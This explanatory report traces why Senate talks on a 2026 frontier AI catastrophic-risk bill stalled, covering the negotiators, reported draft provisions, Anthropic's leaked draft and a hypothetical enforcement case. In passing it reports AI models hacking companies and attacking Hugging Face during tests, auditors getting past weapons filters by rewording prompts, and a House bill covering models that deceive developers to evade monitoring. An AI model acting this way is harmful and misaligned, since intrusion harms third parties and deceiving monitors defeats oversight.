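# Why the Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune AI safety negotiations stalled before the 2026 election

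## Who was negotiating, and what had Congress already tried?

In late summer 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, and John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, were working on a bill about the catastrophic risks of frontier models, such as AI help in making biological or nuclear weapons. Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given time, and only a handful of companies make them. On September 10, the Semafor article *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said the senators might introduce the bill as early as the next week. On September 29, Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that the Senate Commerce Committee would not act before the November midterm election.

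The senators had not released the text of their draft, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from aides, lobbyists and others who spoke to reporters anonymously. The senators themselves have said little on the record.

### What each senator controlled

Thune was the Senate majority leader, who decides which bills come to the floor for a vote and when. In 2024, when Democrats held the majority, then-senator J.D. Vance told Axios (2024) that good bills kept leaving the Commerce Committee and getting no vote. He said, "I put that more on the majority leader than anybody else." A bill co-written by the majority leader should not have had that problem, but Thune was cautious. On September 15 he called the bill the "right approach" and then wondered aloud whether it would get "any traction", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

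By 2026, Cruz chaired the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles many of the Senate's technology bills. The chair decides which bills go on the agenda and when the committee holds a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. In 2024, when Cruz was in the minority, Axios asked him why AI bills were delayed, and he replied that "it is the chairman that controls the markup."

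Klobuchar was the lead Democrat in the talks. She chaired no committee and had no say over the floor schedule, and her main asset was the Democratic votes she might bring. She had previously worked with Thune on an AI bill and with Cruz on the Take It Down Act, a measure against fake explicit images of real people.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, however, led the committee's Democrats as ranking member, the title of the minority party's senior member on a committee. Roll Call reported in mid-September that she was not taking part in the talks, though she had given feedback in the past. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that she had taken her concerns to the social network X. In October, after the talks had stalled, she released her own framework, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

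On September 28, the day before Semafor reported the standstill, the Senate passed another Commerce bill, the Protect College Sports Act, by 77 votes to 22, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican News* (2026). Cruz and Cantwell had written that bill together. A college sports bill proves little about an AI bill, but the vote shows that a large Commerce bill could still pass the Senate that close to the election when the committee's chair and ranking member both wanted it.

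### From a draft to a law

Any senator can introduce a bill alone. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four bills touching on AI that one Democrat, Mark Warner of Virginia, introduced in July alone. Passing a bill is harder. It goes to a committee and normally stays there unless the chair puts it on a markup agenda. If the committee approves it, it waits on the Senate's calendar until the majority leader calls it up. Most bills then need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate (cloture) before a simple majority can pass them. The House of Representatives has to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

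The leader can avoid the 60-vote hurdle by asking for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote, but any senator can block it by objecting. Even this shortcut is slow. According to LegiList, a bill-tracking site, the Commerce Committee received one bill that took this route in January 2025, approved it in February 2026 and formally reported it to the Senate in April. The Senate passed it without objection on May 11, and it then went to the House.

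An AI safety bill was unlikely to get unanimous support, so it would realistically need 60 votes. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats in June 2025. Even with every Republican in favor, a bill would need seven Democratic votes, plus one more for each Republican who opposed it.

Cruz had more freedom to act inside the committee, where Republicans could in theory outvote the Democrats on anything. On August 5 the members split along party lines, 15 to 13, on a bill requiring pornography sites to check ages. But the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* noted that members would have to vote again to satisfy Senate rules on in-person attendance. Democrats could also boycott markups. Cruz had to reschedule one in March 2026 after they did so, as Legis1 (2026) reported. When they boycotted another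 in November, the committee approved twelve bills without them. Republican attendance probably explains the different outcomes, since a committee cannot send a bill to the floor unless a majority of its members are physically present.

Cruz could probably have pushed a Republican bill out of committee, but it would then have needed 60 votes in the Senate. He repeatedly said he did not want to do this. When Roll Call asked him in September about an AI markup, he said his committee was "working hard" on one and added, "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?"

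### The Thune-Klobuchar bill of the previous Congress

In November 2023, Sen. John Thune's office announced a predecessor to the 2026 draft, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (*Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill*, 2023). The bill's six original sponsors, three from each party, all sat on the Commerce Committee, which approved an amended version on July 31, 2024.

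The approved text, which survives as the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), sorted AI systems by what people use them for. Sen. John Thune's office, in *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), set out the duties that went with each group. In brief:

| Group | Uses it covered | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
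| Generative AI on online platforms | Producing content that users see | Tell users clearly before they interact with the content |
| High-impact systems | Making decisions, largely in place of people, about someone's access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care, government services or insurance | Send the Commerce Department a transparency report before deployment and every year afterwards |
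| Critical-impact systems | Making or assisting decisions about biometric identification without consent, the direct running of critical infrastructure, or criminal justice | Carry out detailed risk assessments and certify compliance with federal testing standards |

A system counted as high-impact or critical-impact only if its use posed a significant risk to safety or violated legal rights. Companies that deployed critical-impact systems would self-certify. The Commerce Department could not issue testing standards until it had sent a five-year plan to Congress and to an advisory committee drawn from industry. It could also exempt companies that applied. A company that found it was not complying had to tell the department immediately and propose a fix, and the department could then order further action.

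The old bill had no category for models that were dangerous because of what they could do, an obvious gap given the worries of 2026. Its reporting and certification duties fell on whoever put a system to one of the listed uses, and biological and nuclear weapons were not among the uses that triggered a duty. The developer of a high-impact system had to give the deployer information, including the model's known or foreseeable risks. The closest the bill came to addressing frontier safety was to instruct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to study ways of detecting and limiting "anomalous behavior" in AI systems.

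Aides nevertheless told Roll Call in September 2026 that the new draft built on this legislation. They had reason to know, but the claim is hard to check while the draft is unreleased. Cruz said on X, as Gold reported, that the new bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", so at least its central subject must have been new. The partnership between Thune and Klobuchar, or the Commerce Department's role, may have carried over more than the wording did.

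The old bill never got a floor vote. On the day the committee approved it, Thune said he hoped that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, would bring it to the floor. Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023* shows that Cantwell, who chaired the committee then, formally reported the bill only on December 18, 2024, about four and a half months after the committee approved it. The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

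Cruz had been skeptical of AI safety legislation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* contains his opening statement at the July 2024 markup, in which he attacked many of that day's AI bills as steps toward European-style regulation, though he did not single out Thune's. He said of the kind of risk at issue in the negotiations two years later that "these existential dangers are all theoretical; we've never actually seen such damage from AI."

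### Other attempts in 2026

The new Congress spent the first half of 2026 mostly on other parts of AI policy. In March the White House published a framework of recommendations for a national AI law. Mueller (2026) reported in *White House doubles down on AI bill* that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, told a forum that the task was to find "a bipartisan piece of legislation that can pass both houses of Congress". Kratsios called this a big challenge but said the administration was very optimistic about getting something done in 2026.

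Democrats opposed the framework, and within a week Republicans were divided over it. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* listed the sticking points as children's online safety, copyright, and the power and land that data centers use, but did not include catastrophic risk. On children's safety, some Republicans wanted to make platforms liable for harm, while others preferred transparency rules and parental controls.

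By June the effort had narrowed to a package under Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Her spokesperson told Axios that she was leading negotiations with the White House (*White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*, 2026). The package would combine the Kids Online Safety Act, protections for creators against AI copies of them, and age checks with preemption, a federal law's power to stop states from making or enforcing their own laws on the same matter. An earlier attempt at preemption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop Cruz's proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Cruz himself voted to remove it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

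On July 20, President Trump met Blackburn and Cruz at the White House to discuss the package but gave no final endorsement, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026), which cited reports from Politico and Punchbowl News. Politico's unnamed sources said Cruz doubted the package could pass the Senate, while Punchbowl News later reported that he would support it. The day after the meeting, Cruz said publicly that if Blackburn introduced her bill with narrow preemption language, "it's my intention to mark it up", according to NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade group, which called this a pivot from his earlier stance.

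According to press reports, Cruz planned to hold a markup of AI bills on July 29. He had told Politico in June that the session was for legislation with "a real chance of passing into law", and that he would choose the bills after seeing where the parties could agree. Duball noted that the committee had scheduled nothing as of July 21.

The July 29 markup almost certainly never took place. The Senate Commerce Committee numbers its markups, and there was none between *Executive Session 23* (2026) on July 22 and *Executive Session 24* (2026) on August 5. The July 22 session covered bills on subjects such as supersonic aircraft, broadband permits and hurricane-hunting planes. On July 29, Cruz met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on Capitol Hill.

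The August 5 session took up five bills on children's safety. Three concerned AI chatbots and toys, but none dealt with catastrophic risk. The committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act, one piece of Blackburn's package, by voice vote. In his prepared remarks, Cruz described that bill as a set of guardrails for platforms that minors use and did not mention state AI laws.

A frontier AI bill was in the works by then. Franklin Square Tech Weekly, a Washington technology-policy newsletter, reported at the start of August that Cruz had confirmed that a separate markup of a bipartisan framework for frontier models would be delayed until after the August recess. Lawmakers were still negotiating over mandatory safety testing, government oversight and what companies must do to reduce risks. The newsletter is the only source for Cruz's confirmation, and the link between this framework and the Thune-Klobuchar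 bill is an inference, though the timing fits. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reported that Klobuchar said at a July 30 hearing that she and Thune would advance an AI bill "immediately" after the recess. The same day, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests.

Klobuchar had publicly promised a bill about six weeks before Semafor's September 10 report, in which Gold described one already under way. These dates correct the common impression, repeated in LaCasse's (2026) summary of the report, that the bill was largely motivated by the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Gold's report did open with that warning and its effect on lawmakers.

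## What happened between September 9 and September 29?

In the week of September 7, about six weeks after Klobuchar promised a bill, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. He said he left partly because those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Alarm about AI grew after the announcement, according to the Reuters story *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). Gold wrote that the warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, who were still on summer recess.

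### Why expectations rose

Coxon's warning followed a summer in which AI models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. In July, a test by OpenAI set off a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called OpenAI's conduct in the Hugging Face case "reckless". LaCasse reported that Hawley had sent Sam Altman 16 questions about it, with answers due by October 1, and that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate.

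The companies were also pressing Congress. On September 9, OpenAI published a call for national safety rules, written by its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane. Punchbowl News reported that the company emailed congressional offices the same day, urging them to act. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. He also invited colleagues from both parties to a closed briefing the following week with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others.

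It is harder to show that any of this influenced the three negotiators. Klobuchar made her promise before Coxon resigned, and neither she nor Cruz mentioned Coxon in the statements Gold quoted. The resignation probably raised public expectations of a bill, and press interest in one, more than it changed what the senators were doing.

### September 10 and 11

Semafor published Gold's story about the bill's momentum before 5 a.m. on Thursday, September 10. The two claims that drew the most attention were that the senators might introduce the bill "as early as next week" and that it was the only option with a chance before 2027. Both came from unnamed sources, and Gold did not say how many sources there were or whom they worked for.

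The senators' on-the-record statements were more modest. Klobuchar said in a statement that she was working on a bipartisan agreement on "commonsense guardrails" and that "it's clear we need to act now and not wait." Cruz posted on X that he was "working with" Klobuchar and Thune. Gold did not quote Thune. The two statements confirm that the talks were real, but neither senator gave a date, and their wording indicates that they had not yet reached an agreement.

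Still, the sources' forecast was plausible. The following week would be the Senate's first full week back, when Klobuchar's July promise would have come due. At least a draft of the text also existed, since Gold reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving Senate and House staff comments on it.

The phrase "before 2027" includes the lame duck session, the weeks after an election when the outgoing Congress still sits. LaCasse's summary of Gold's story instead described the only realistic chance of passing a bill "prior to the midterms", a much bolder prediction than the one Semafor printed. LaCasse's own view was that the chance of passing anything before the election "may be remote". Nobody in Gold's story predicted that the bill would become law by November.

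The mood had apparently turned by the next day, Friday, September 11, when Gold reported that disagreements over how far the legislation should go pointed to a "rocky road ahead", though the bill remained the most likely vehicle for action in 2026. The evidence included a public post on X in which Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's ranking member, raised her concerns.

She had posted them on Wednesday, September 9, the day before Semafor reported momentum. The trouble was therefore already public when the first story appeared, although the two stories, read in order, give the impression that a deal came close and then ran into trouble. The second story's headline used the word "reemerge" for the disagreements, which suggests that they were older still.

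Both stories can be true, however, because the three negotiators did not need Cantwell's support to introduce a bill. Gold's sources may have been right that they were close to doing so. But Cruz wanted Democratic support in his committee, and a public objection from its senior Democrat suggested he might not get it. A bill that was close to being introduced could still be far from a markup or a vote.

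On Friday afternoon, Reuters published Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, which attributed its claims more precisely than Semafor had. Two Senate aides described a duty of care, a legal obligation on AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. An aide and a lobbyist involved in the negotiations described a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model's release. Sources are not always this close to a bill's text, although a lobbyist has a client's interests to consider. None of them described a finished bill, and Rozen wrote that the negotiators were still "debating" it.

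### The week of September 14

On Monday, September 14, AI-related stocks fell around the world after the leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development. Rozen, this time citing one Senate aide and one lobbyist familiar with the talks, reported that the senators were still discussing a requirement that companies demonstrate reasonable precautions, and what powers to give the commerce secretary. They were probably not days away from filing the bill if they were still arguing over who would enforce it.

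The House planned to recess from the end of that week until early November, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. A group of House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards.

On Tuesday, September 15, the two Republicans became the first of the negotiators to express doubts publicly. Thune questioned whether the bill would get any traction, mentioning no particular dispute, only "everything going on right now". He told reporters that he was still working with Klobuchar, so he seems to have doubted that enough other senators would take the bill up.

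Cruz's remark the same day was narrower. He said the question was whether there would be bipartisan agreement, implying that a markup depended on a deal with Democrats and that he did not have one.

John Barrasso of Wyoming, who counts Republican votes as majority whip, was blunter. He told Roll Call that talks about AI were continuing but that he did not see a solution "to the point that it's going to have a vote", citing the short time available and other priorities. He was speaking about AI legislation in general, so his remark is weaker evidence about this bill than Thune's or Cruz's. Several senators also told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day, although Coxon's warning had come the week before and Thune, who co-wrote the bill, led the party in the Senate.

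Apart from the account of the lunch, all of these doubts about timing came from named senators speaking to reporters. Roll Call itself judged that action before the election looked unlikely, because neither party had settled on a plan and no bill seemed to have a critical mass of support.

On Wednesday, September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". In support, they quoted Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who said that passing an AI bill would be impossible "certainly, before the midterms; likely, during the lame duck."

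Kennedy was not part of the talks and was promoting his own proposal. He planned to ask for unanimous consent that day for a bill requiring a "kill switch" to shut down an AI system, controlled by companies rather than the government. He told Semafor that the kill switch seemed the only idea that could be done soon. Promoting his own bill may have influenced his pessimism about everyone else's, but his view matched what Barrasso had said the day before.

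Semafor's reporting thus went from "momentum" to "essentially shut" in six days. The change is smaller than it looks, because the first story was about introducing a bill and its chances before 2027, while the second was about getting something done before the election. A bill introduced on September 17 could have been consistent with both stories, but none was introduced that day, and the talks had still not produced one by the end of the month.

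The public record of the negotiations is thin for the rest of September. On September 25, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported in TIME that lawmakers were finding little agreement on what to do about AI's risks, despite mounting pressure to act. The article describes Congress as a whole and does not show when the three senators got stuck, and there may have been no such moment.

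### The standstill

On Tuesday, September 29, Semafor reported that the talks had stalled. The story is the best-sourced of its reports on the bill. Everett and Gold attributed both main points, that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election, to Cruz and Klobuchar by name. Cruz, a Republican, and Klobuchar, a Democrat, were both in the negotiations, and neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate the bad news. The more hopeful news on September 10 had come from people Gold did not identify.

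Cruz gave the only explanation for the delay. He said he wanted to go ahead, but "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", so "any markup would have to be during a lame duck." He added, "I'm frustrated by that."

This answers the question he had asked two weeks earlier, but Cruz did not say which provision was in dispute or who was holding out. By "bipartisan agreement" he could have meant agreement with Klobuchar on the text, or the support of the committee's other Democrats, including Cantwell, whom he would need for the kind of markup he wanted. The second reading fits his behavior over the summer, when he kept tying AI markups to what both parties could accept, but his words allow either. He did not say that the talks had failed, and his use of "yet" and mention of a lame duck markup both suggest a delay.

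The delay was still substantial. On September 10, the senators had seemed perhaps a week away from introducing a bipartisan bill. Everett and Gold now reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce one before the election. Any of the three could have filed a bill alone, but none did, which suggests that they preferred no bill to one without a deal, though none of them put it that way.

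Later that Tuesday Cruz had to discuss the negotiations again, this time on the Senate floor, when Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that did not yet have a number. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set enforceable standards, and developers of frontier models would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

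Warner called the request "as pared down as possible" and said that every senator he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, both Democrats, spoke in favor, but Cruz objected.

When Cruz blocked the safety bill, he said that he shared the concerns about AI safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risk. Hours earlier, Semafor had reported the standstill, with Cruz as one of its sources. The two statements are compatible if "standstill" means that the senators had stopped making progress but were still talking. Cruz also had a reason to stress the continuing work, since he needed to show that he had an alternative to the bill he was blocking.

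His objections to Warner's bill were more specific than anything he had told Semafor. He thought it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, he wanted a role for "independent judges", and he said that federal standards had to deal with the patchwork of state AI laws. These remarks show what he wanted from a deal, but not what had stopped his own bill, because he was talking about Warner's. His request for judges matches what Reuters' sources had said about the draft on September 11.

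Cruz told the Senate that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". Schatz took a similar view on timing, telling reporters that senators should take up the issue in the lame duck session unless an AI catastrophe happened before the election, in which case they should come back to Washington to deal with it. The talks seem to have continued. Probably in late October, Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl News report that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill before disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

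## What would the draft bill have required?

Rozen's two Reuters stories contain nearly all the reported detail about the draft's provisions. The September 11 story outlined the draft, and the September 14 story added the commerce secretary's powers. Different sources described different parts of the draft.

| Reported provision | Who described it to Reuters |
|---|---|
| AI developers have a duty of care | Two Senate aides |
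| Companies must design products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" | One Senate aide |
| The commerce secretary can ask for proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps | A Senate aide and a lobbyist familiar with the talks |
| The secretary can send government auditors to test products | The same aide and lobbyist |
| The government can block the release of models it considers unsafe | A Senate aide and a source familiar with the deliberations |
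| Federal courts have a role when the government wants to block a model | A Senate aide and a lobbyist involved in the negotiations |
| States cannot enforce their own laws on certain AI risks | Two Senate aides on September 11, then an aide and a second lobbyist on September 14 |
| The law applies only to the most advanced models | Reuters gave no source |

These descriptions may come from as few as four people, since the same aides could have been sources for both stories. Other coverage adds little independent support. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), on the technology site The Next Web, retells the first Reuters story.

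The senators' statements support parts of the account. Klobuchar told Reuters she wanted developers "to work with government experts to verify and test models", which fits the reported audits. Cruz's later request for "independent judges" fits the reported role for courts. Neither mentioned a duty of care in those remarks.

### The duty of care and the secretary's powers

A company meets a duty of care by taking reasonable steps, even if something later goes wrong. The law does not have to list which tests to run or which safeguards to install, so Congress does not have to keep updating such a list as AI changes. But a company may not know exactly what it must do until a regulator or a judge tells it.

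People ordinarily enforce a duty of care by suing after they have been hurt. That works badly for catastrophes, where the damage could far exceed what any company could pay. The secretary's reported powers would have let the government check on a company before any harm occurred, first by asking for evidence and then, if it wished, testing the product itself. Rozen's sources did not say who the auditors would be, but the Commerce Department already employs AI safety researchers, who would be the obvious choice.

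This would have been a large change from the Thune-Klobuchar bill of 2023, under which companies certified their own compliance. But as the aide and the lobbyist described the new powers, the secretary could choose whether to ask for proof or send auditors, and neither story described a duty to examine every model. Klobuchar's statement suggests a firmer requirement, and Cantwell wanted mandatory tests at the national laboratories.

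Neither Reuters story mentioned fines or a right for injured people to sue, so it is unclear what would have happened to a company that gave the secretary a poor answer. The only reported sanction was a block on the model, and Rozen's sources did not connect a poor answer to a block. A company might have met or breached its duty of care regardless of whether its model was safe to release.

### Blocking a release

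The power to block a model could have worked in two quite different ways, depending on who had to go to court.

In one version, the government orders the company not to release the model, and the order stands unless the company persuades a judge to lift it. In the other, the government has to ask a judge for an injunction, a court order forbidding the model's release or use, and the company can release the model until the judge agrees. Rozen wrote that companies could "challenge that decision in federal court", which sounds like the first version. Cruz's remark about judges fits either, though a senator worried about the Commerce Department's authority would presumably prefer the second.

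According to Newsquawk's summary of the October Punchbowl News report, Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power". If the summary is accurate, the draft would have given the department this power, and "ongoing" could mean either that a block had no end date or that the department could impose one at any time, including after release. The summary is a secondhand account of what unnamed sources said about six weeks after the first Reuters story, and the draft may have changed in between. Rozen reported on September 11 that the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have.

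The sources for the September 14 story said the limits on states were in the same part of the measure as the provisions on federal courts. As reported, the limits were narrower than some coverage implied. Stan wrote that the draft would override state AI laws, but the aides had told Reuters that it would stop states from enforcing laws on "certain risks", such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Even so, preemption of any kind was contentious.

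### The draft that leaked in October

The senators' text does not appear to have leaked. A different draft did, and it is easy to confuse the two.

On October 16, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft (The News International, 2026, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Semafor also treated the text as Anthropic's (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*).

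Anthropic's draft is easy to confuse with the senators' because both gave the Commerce Department and the federal courts a part in blocking dangerous models. But Anthropic's draft relied on outside evaluators to assess companies, while Reuters' sources had described government auditors. It also contained figures that no report attributes to the senators. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) listed a 45-day limit on court orders, a revenue test of $500 million and a computing threshold of 10^25. Such thresholds usually count the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

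Anthropic's draft was last edited on September 29, about two weeks after the Reuters stories and on the day Semafor reported the standstill. The company may have been trying to shape the senators' bill or to replace it. The draft is an example of how a finished bill might resolve questions that the Reuters stories left open, but it is not evidence of what the senators had agreed to.

### A hypothetical case

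Suppose a company is about to release a new model, and its own tests show that the model can sometimes help a trained biologist with steps toward a weapon. The illustration below applies the reported provisions in the most natural order, though Rozen's sources did not describe an order.

1. The company checks whether the law covers its model. Undecided: how the law would identify the most advanced models. A computing threshold would give the company an answer before it started training. A test of capabilities might not give one until the model existed.

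2. The commerce secretary asks for proof of reasonable steps. The company sends its test results, a description of the filters that refuse questions about weapons, and its plan for protecting the model from theft. Undecided: how the secretary would find out about the model in the first place, and how long the company would have to reply. Reuters reported no deadline like the 45 days in Warner's bill.

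3. Government auditors test the model and find that they can get past the filters by rewording their questions. Undecided: whether the company must delay the release while they work, whether they may also test a version without filters, and whether the company can see and dispute their findings.

4. The government moves to block the release. The company replies that it did everything a careful developer would do. This may be true and still not help, because the reported power depended on whether the model was unsafe. Undecided: which official would make that judgment, and on what evidence.

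5. The case reaches a federal court, either because the company challenges an order or because the government has to request one. Undecided: which side must prove its case, how much weight the judge should give to the auditors' findings, and whether the company may release the model in the meantime.

6. The government wins, and the company retrains the model and wants to try again. Undecided: how long the block lasts and whether the new version needs a fresh review. If the limits on states had survived, a state attorney general who still thought the model dangerous might have been unable to enforce a state law on weapons risks against the company.

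The first two steps resemble ordinary regulation, in which a company keeps records and an agency asks to see them. The later steps are more unusual because the government would be trying to block a product that had not yet hurt anyone.

### Why the gaps mattered

Some of these gaps are details that a department could settle by regulation after a bill passed, but four would have determined how strong the law was.

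Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". One common approach is to compare a company with others in its industry, but here there would be very few to compare. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. If all three skipped an expensive test, each could argue that skipping it was normal. Companies would probably like this standard, but a judge could still decide years later that the whole industry had been careless.

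A vague standard gives a regulator flexibility but is hard to enforce, because a company with good lawyers can defend almost any precautions as reasonable. The government could instead write the standards itself. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards set by the government and for compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Rozen's sources did not say whether the Commerce Department could issue standards under the senators' draft. Anthropic's draft would not have let the department define what counts as a safe model, according to Hashim.

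The commerce secretary, the auditors and a federal judge might look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is unsafe. The secretary is a political appointee, the auditors would be technical staff, and the judge would probably know little about AI. A company deciding whether to spend heavily on training a model would want to know who would make the final decision. It might also worry that an administration could use the power to declare a model unsafe to punish a company it disliked.

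The definition of "unsafe" matters as much as who applies it. The News International reported that Anthropic's draft allowed a model to be blocked only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. These thresholds give a company some certainty, but a regulator would find it hard to show an imminent threat from a model that nobody outside the company had used. The auditors in the hypothetical case could show that the model gives dangerous help, but probably not that a particular person was about to use it in an attack. A lower standard, such as a substantial increase in risk, would make it easier to block that model, but also to block a safe one by mistake.

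The government's power would depend partly on whether it could block a release while a court considered the case. Lawsuits are slow compared with AI releases. If a block took effect immediately, a company could win in court and still lose months of sales to its competitors, so it might accept whatever changes the government wanted rather than sue. If the company could release the model while the case went on, the government might win too late, especially if the company had published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because nobody can recall the copies.

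According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would have required the Commerce Department to petition a court to block a model, and the court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The court would have had to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model unblocked. Reuters' accounts of the senators' version mention no instructions to judges, so it is impossible to say whether that version would have favored companies or the government in a close case.

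The negotiators described the risks the bill would cover in different ways. Cruz mentioned only biological and nuclear threats, while Klobuchar told Reuters she wanted oversight of "the greatest risks posed by AI models". Thune spoke on September 14 of "more consequential threats". These statements are compatible, but Klobuchar's could cover much more than Cruz's. Cantwell, who was outside the talks, also wanted tests for whether a model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks.

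The difference mattered in practice in September 2026 because the incidents that alarmed Congress that summer involved AI models breaking into computer systems rather than helping to build weapons. Under a law limited to biological and nuclear threats, the secretary might have had no authority to ask about them. Even a broader law might have missed some of them if it covered only model releases, since a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

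In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. The bill defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of the model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. It also defines "deploy", which can determine whether a rule applies before or after outsiders can use a model. Reuters' sources described no comparable definitions in the Senate draft, though the text that companies and advocacy groups were reading may have had some.

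The list of risks could also have determined how much authority states lost. The aide who gave nuclear and biological weapons as examples was describing the limits on state enforcement, and Rozen did not report whether the same list applied to the duty of care. If it did, each risk the senators added to the federal law would have been one more that states could not police. If the two lists differed, states could have been barred from policing some risks that the federal government had no power to address.

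## How far apart were the senators on federal oversight?

The senators publicly gave their own views on only a few parts of the bill, including the list of risks. Cruz and Klobuchar each gave a sentence or two in early September, and Thune's spokesperson declined to discuss the negotiations with Rozen. Cantwell, who was outside the talks, said more than any of them. She and Cruz were clearly far apart. It is much harder to judge how far apart Cruz was from Klobuchar, with whom he had to agree on a text.

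### Cruz's position

In his post on X, Cruz described a bill on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" and named no other kind of risk.

There is a good case for a bill that narrow. A biological or nuclear attack could kill a great many people, and a court could do little about it afterwards. The federal government knows more about these weapons than any AI company and keeps much of that knowledge secret, so companies cannot do all of the testing well on their own. A narrow bill is also easier to pass. Few senators would want to defend an AI model that helps people build a bioweapon, but a bill that tried to cover every serious danger would give each of them something to dislike.

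When Cruz blocked Warner's bill on September 29, he also said he would prefer a role for "independent judges" in making the decisions. A recent case shows why a senator might want judges involved. The policy newsletter AI & Tech Brief reported in *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) that a San Francisco court issued a preliminary injunction in March against the government's efforts to blacklist Anthropic. Tim Hwang, a lawyer at the Foundation for American Innovation, told the newsletter that the ruling was encouraging. His organization had argued in a related case that the government may designate companies as "supply chain risks" but must follow the procedures Congress laid down. A judge could likewise check an administration that misused a power to block AI models.

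Democrats had at least as much reason as Cruz to worry about this, since President Trump's commerce secretary would have been the first to use the new powers.

### Klobuchar's position

Klobuchar told Reuters that she was working toward "government oversight of the greatest risks posed by AI models", including "requiring" developers to work with government experts to verify and test the models. She was describing her aim in an unfinished negotiation, so her statement is not evidence that Cruz or Thune had accepted it.

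She also did not specify what "work with" meant. The government might test a model the company had handed over, or the company might run the tests itself while officials helped design them and checked the results. The second arrangement would be cheaper and faster but would give the company more influence over what officials saw.

Joint testing has a practical advantage over testing by either side alone. A developer's staff know how to get the most out of their own model, and a clumsy test can miss a dangerous ability. Government scientists know which advice would help someone build a weapon and which is already in textbooks. Klobuchar's wording was also loose enough to keep both Cruz and Cantwell interested, which was useful for the lead Democrat in the talks but makes her position harder to determine.

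### Cantwell's position

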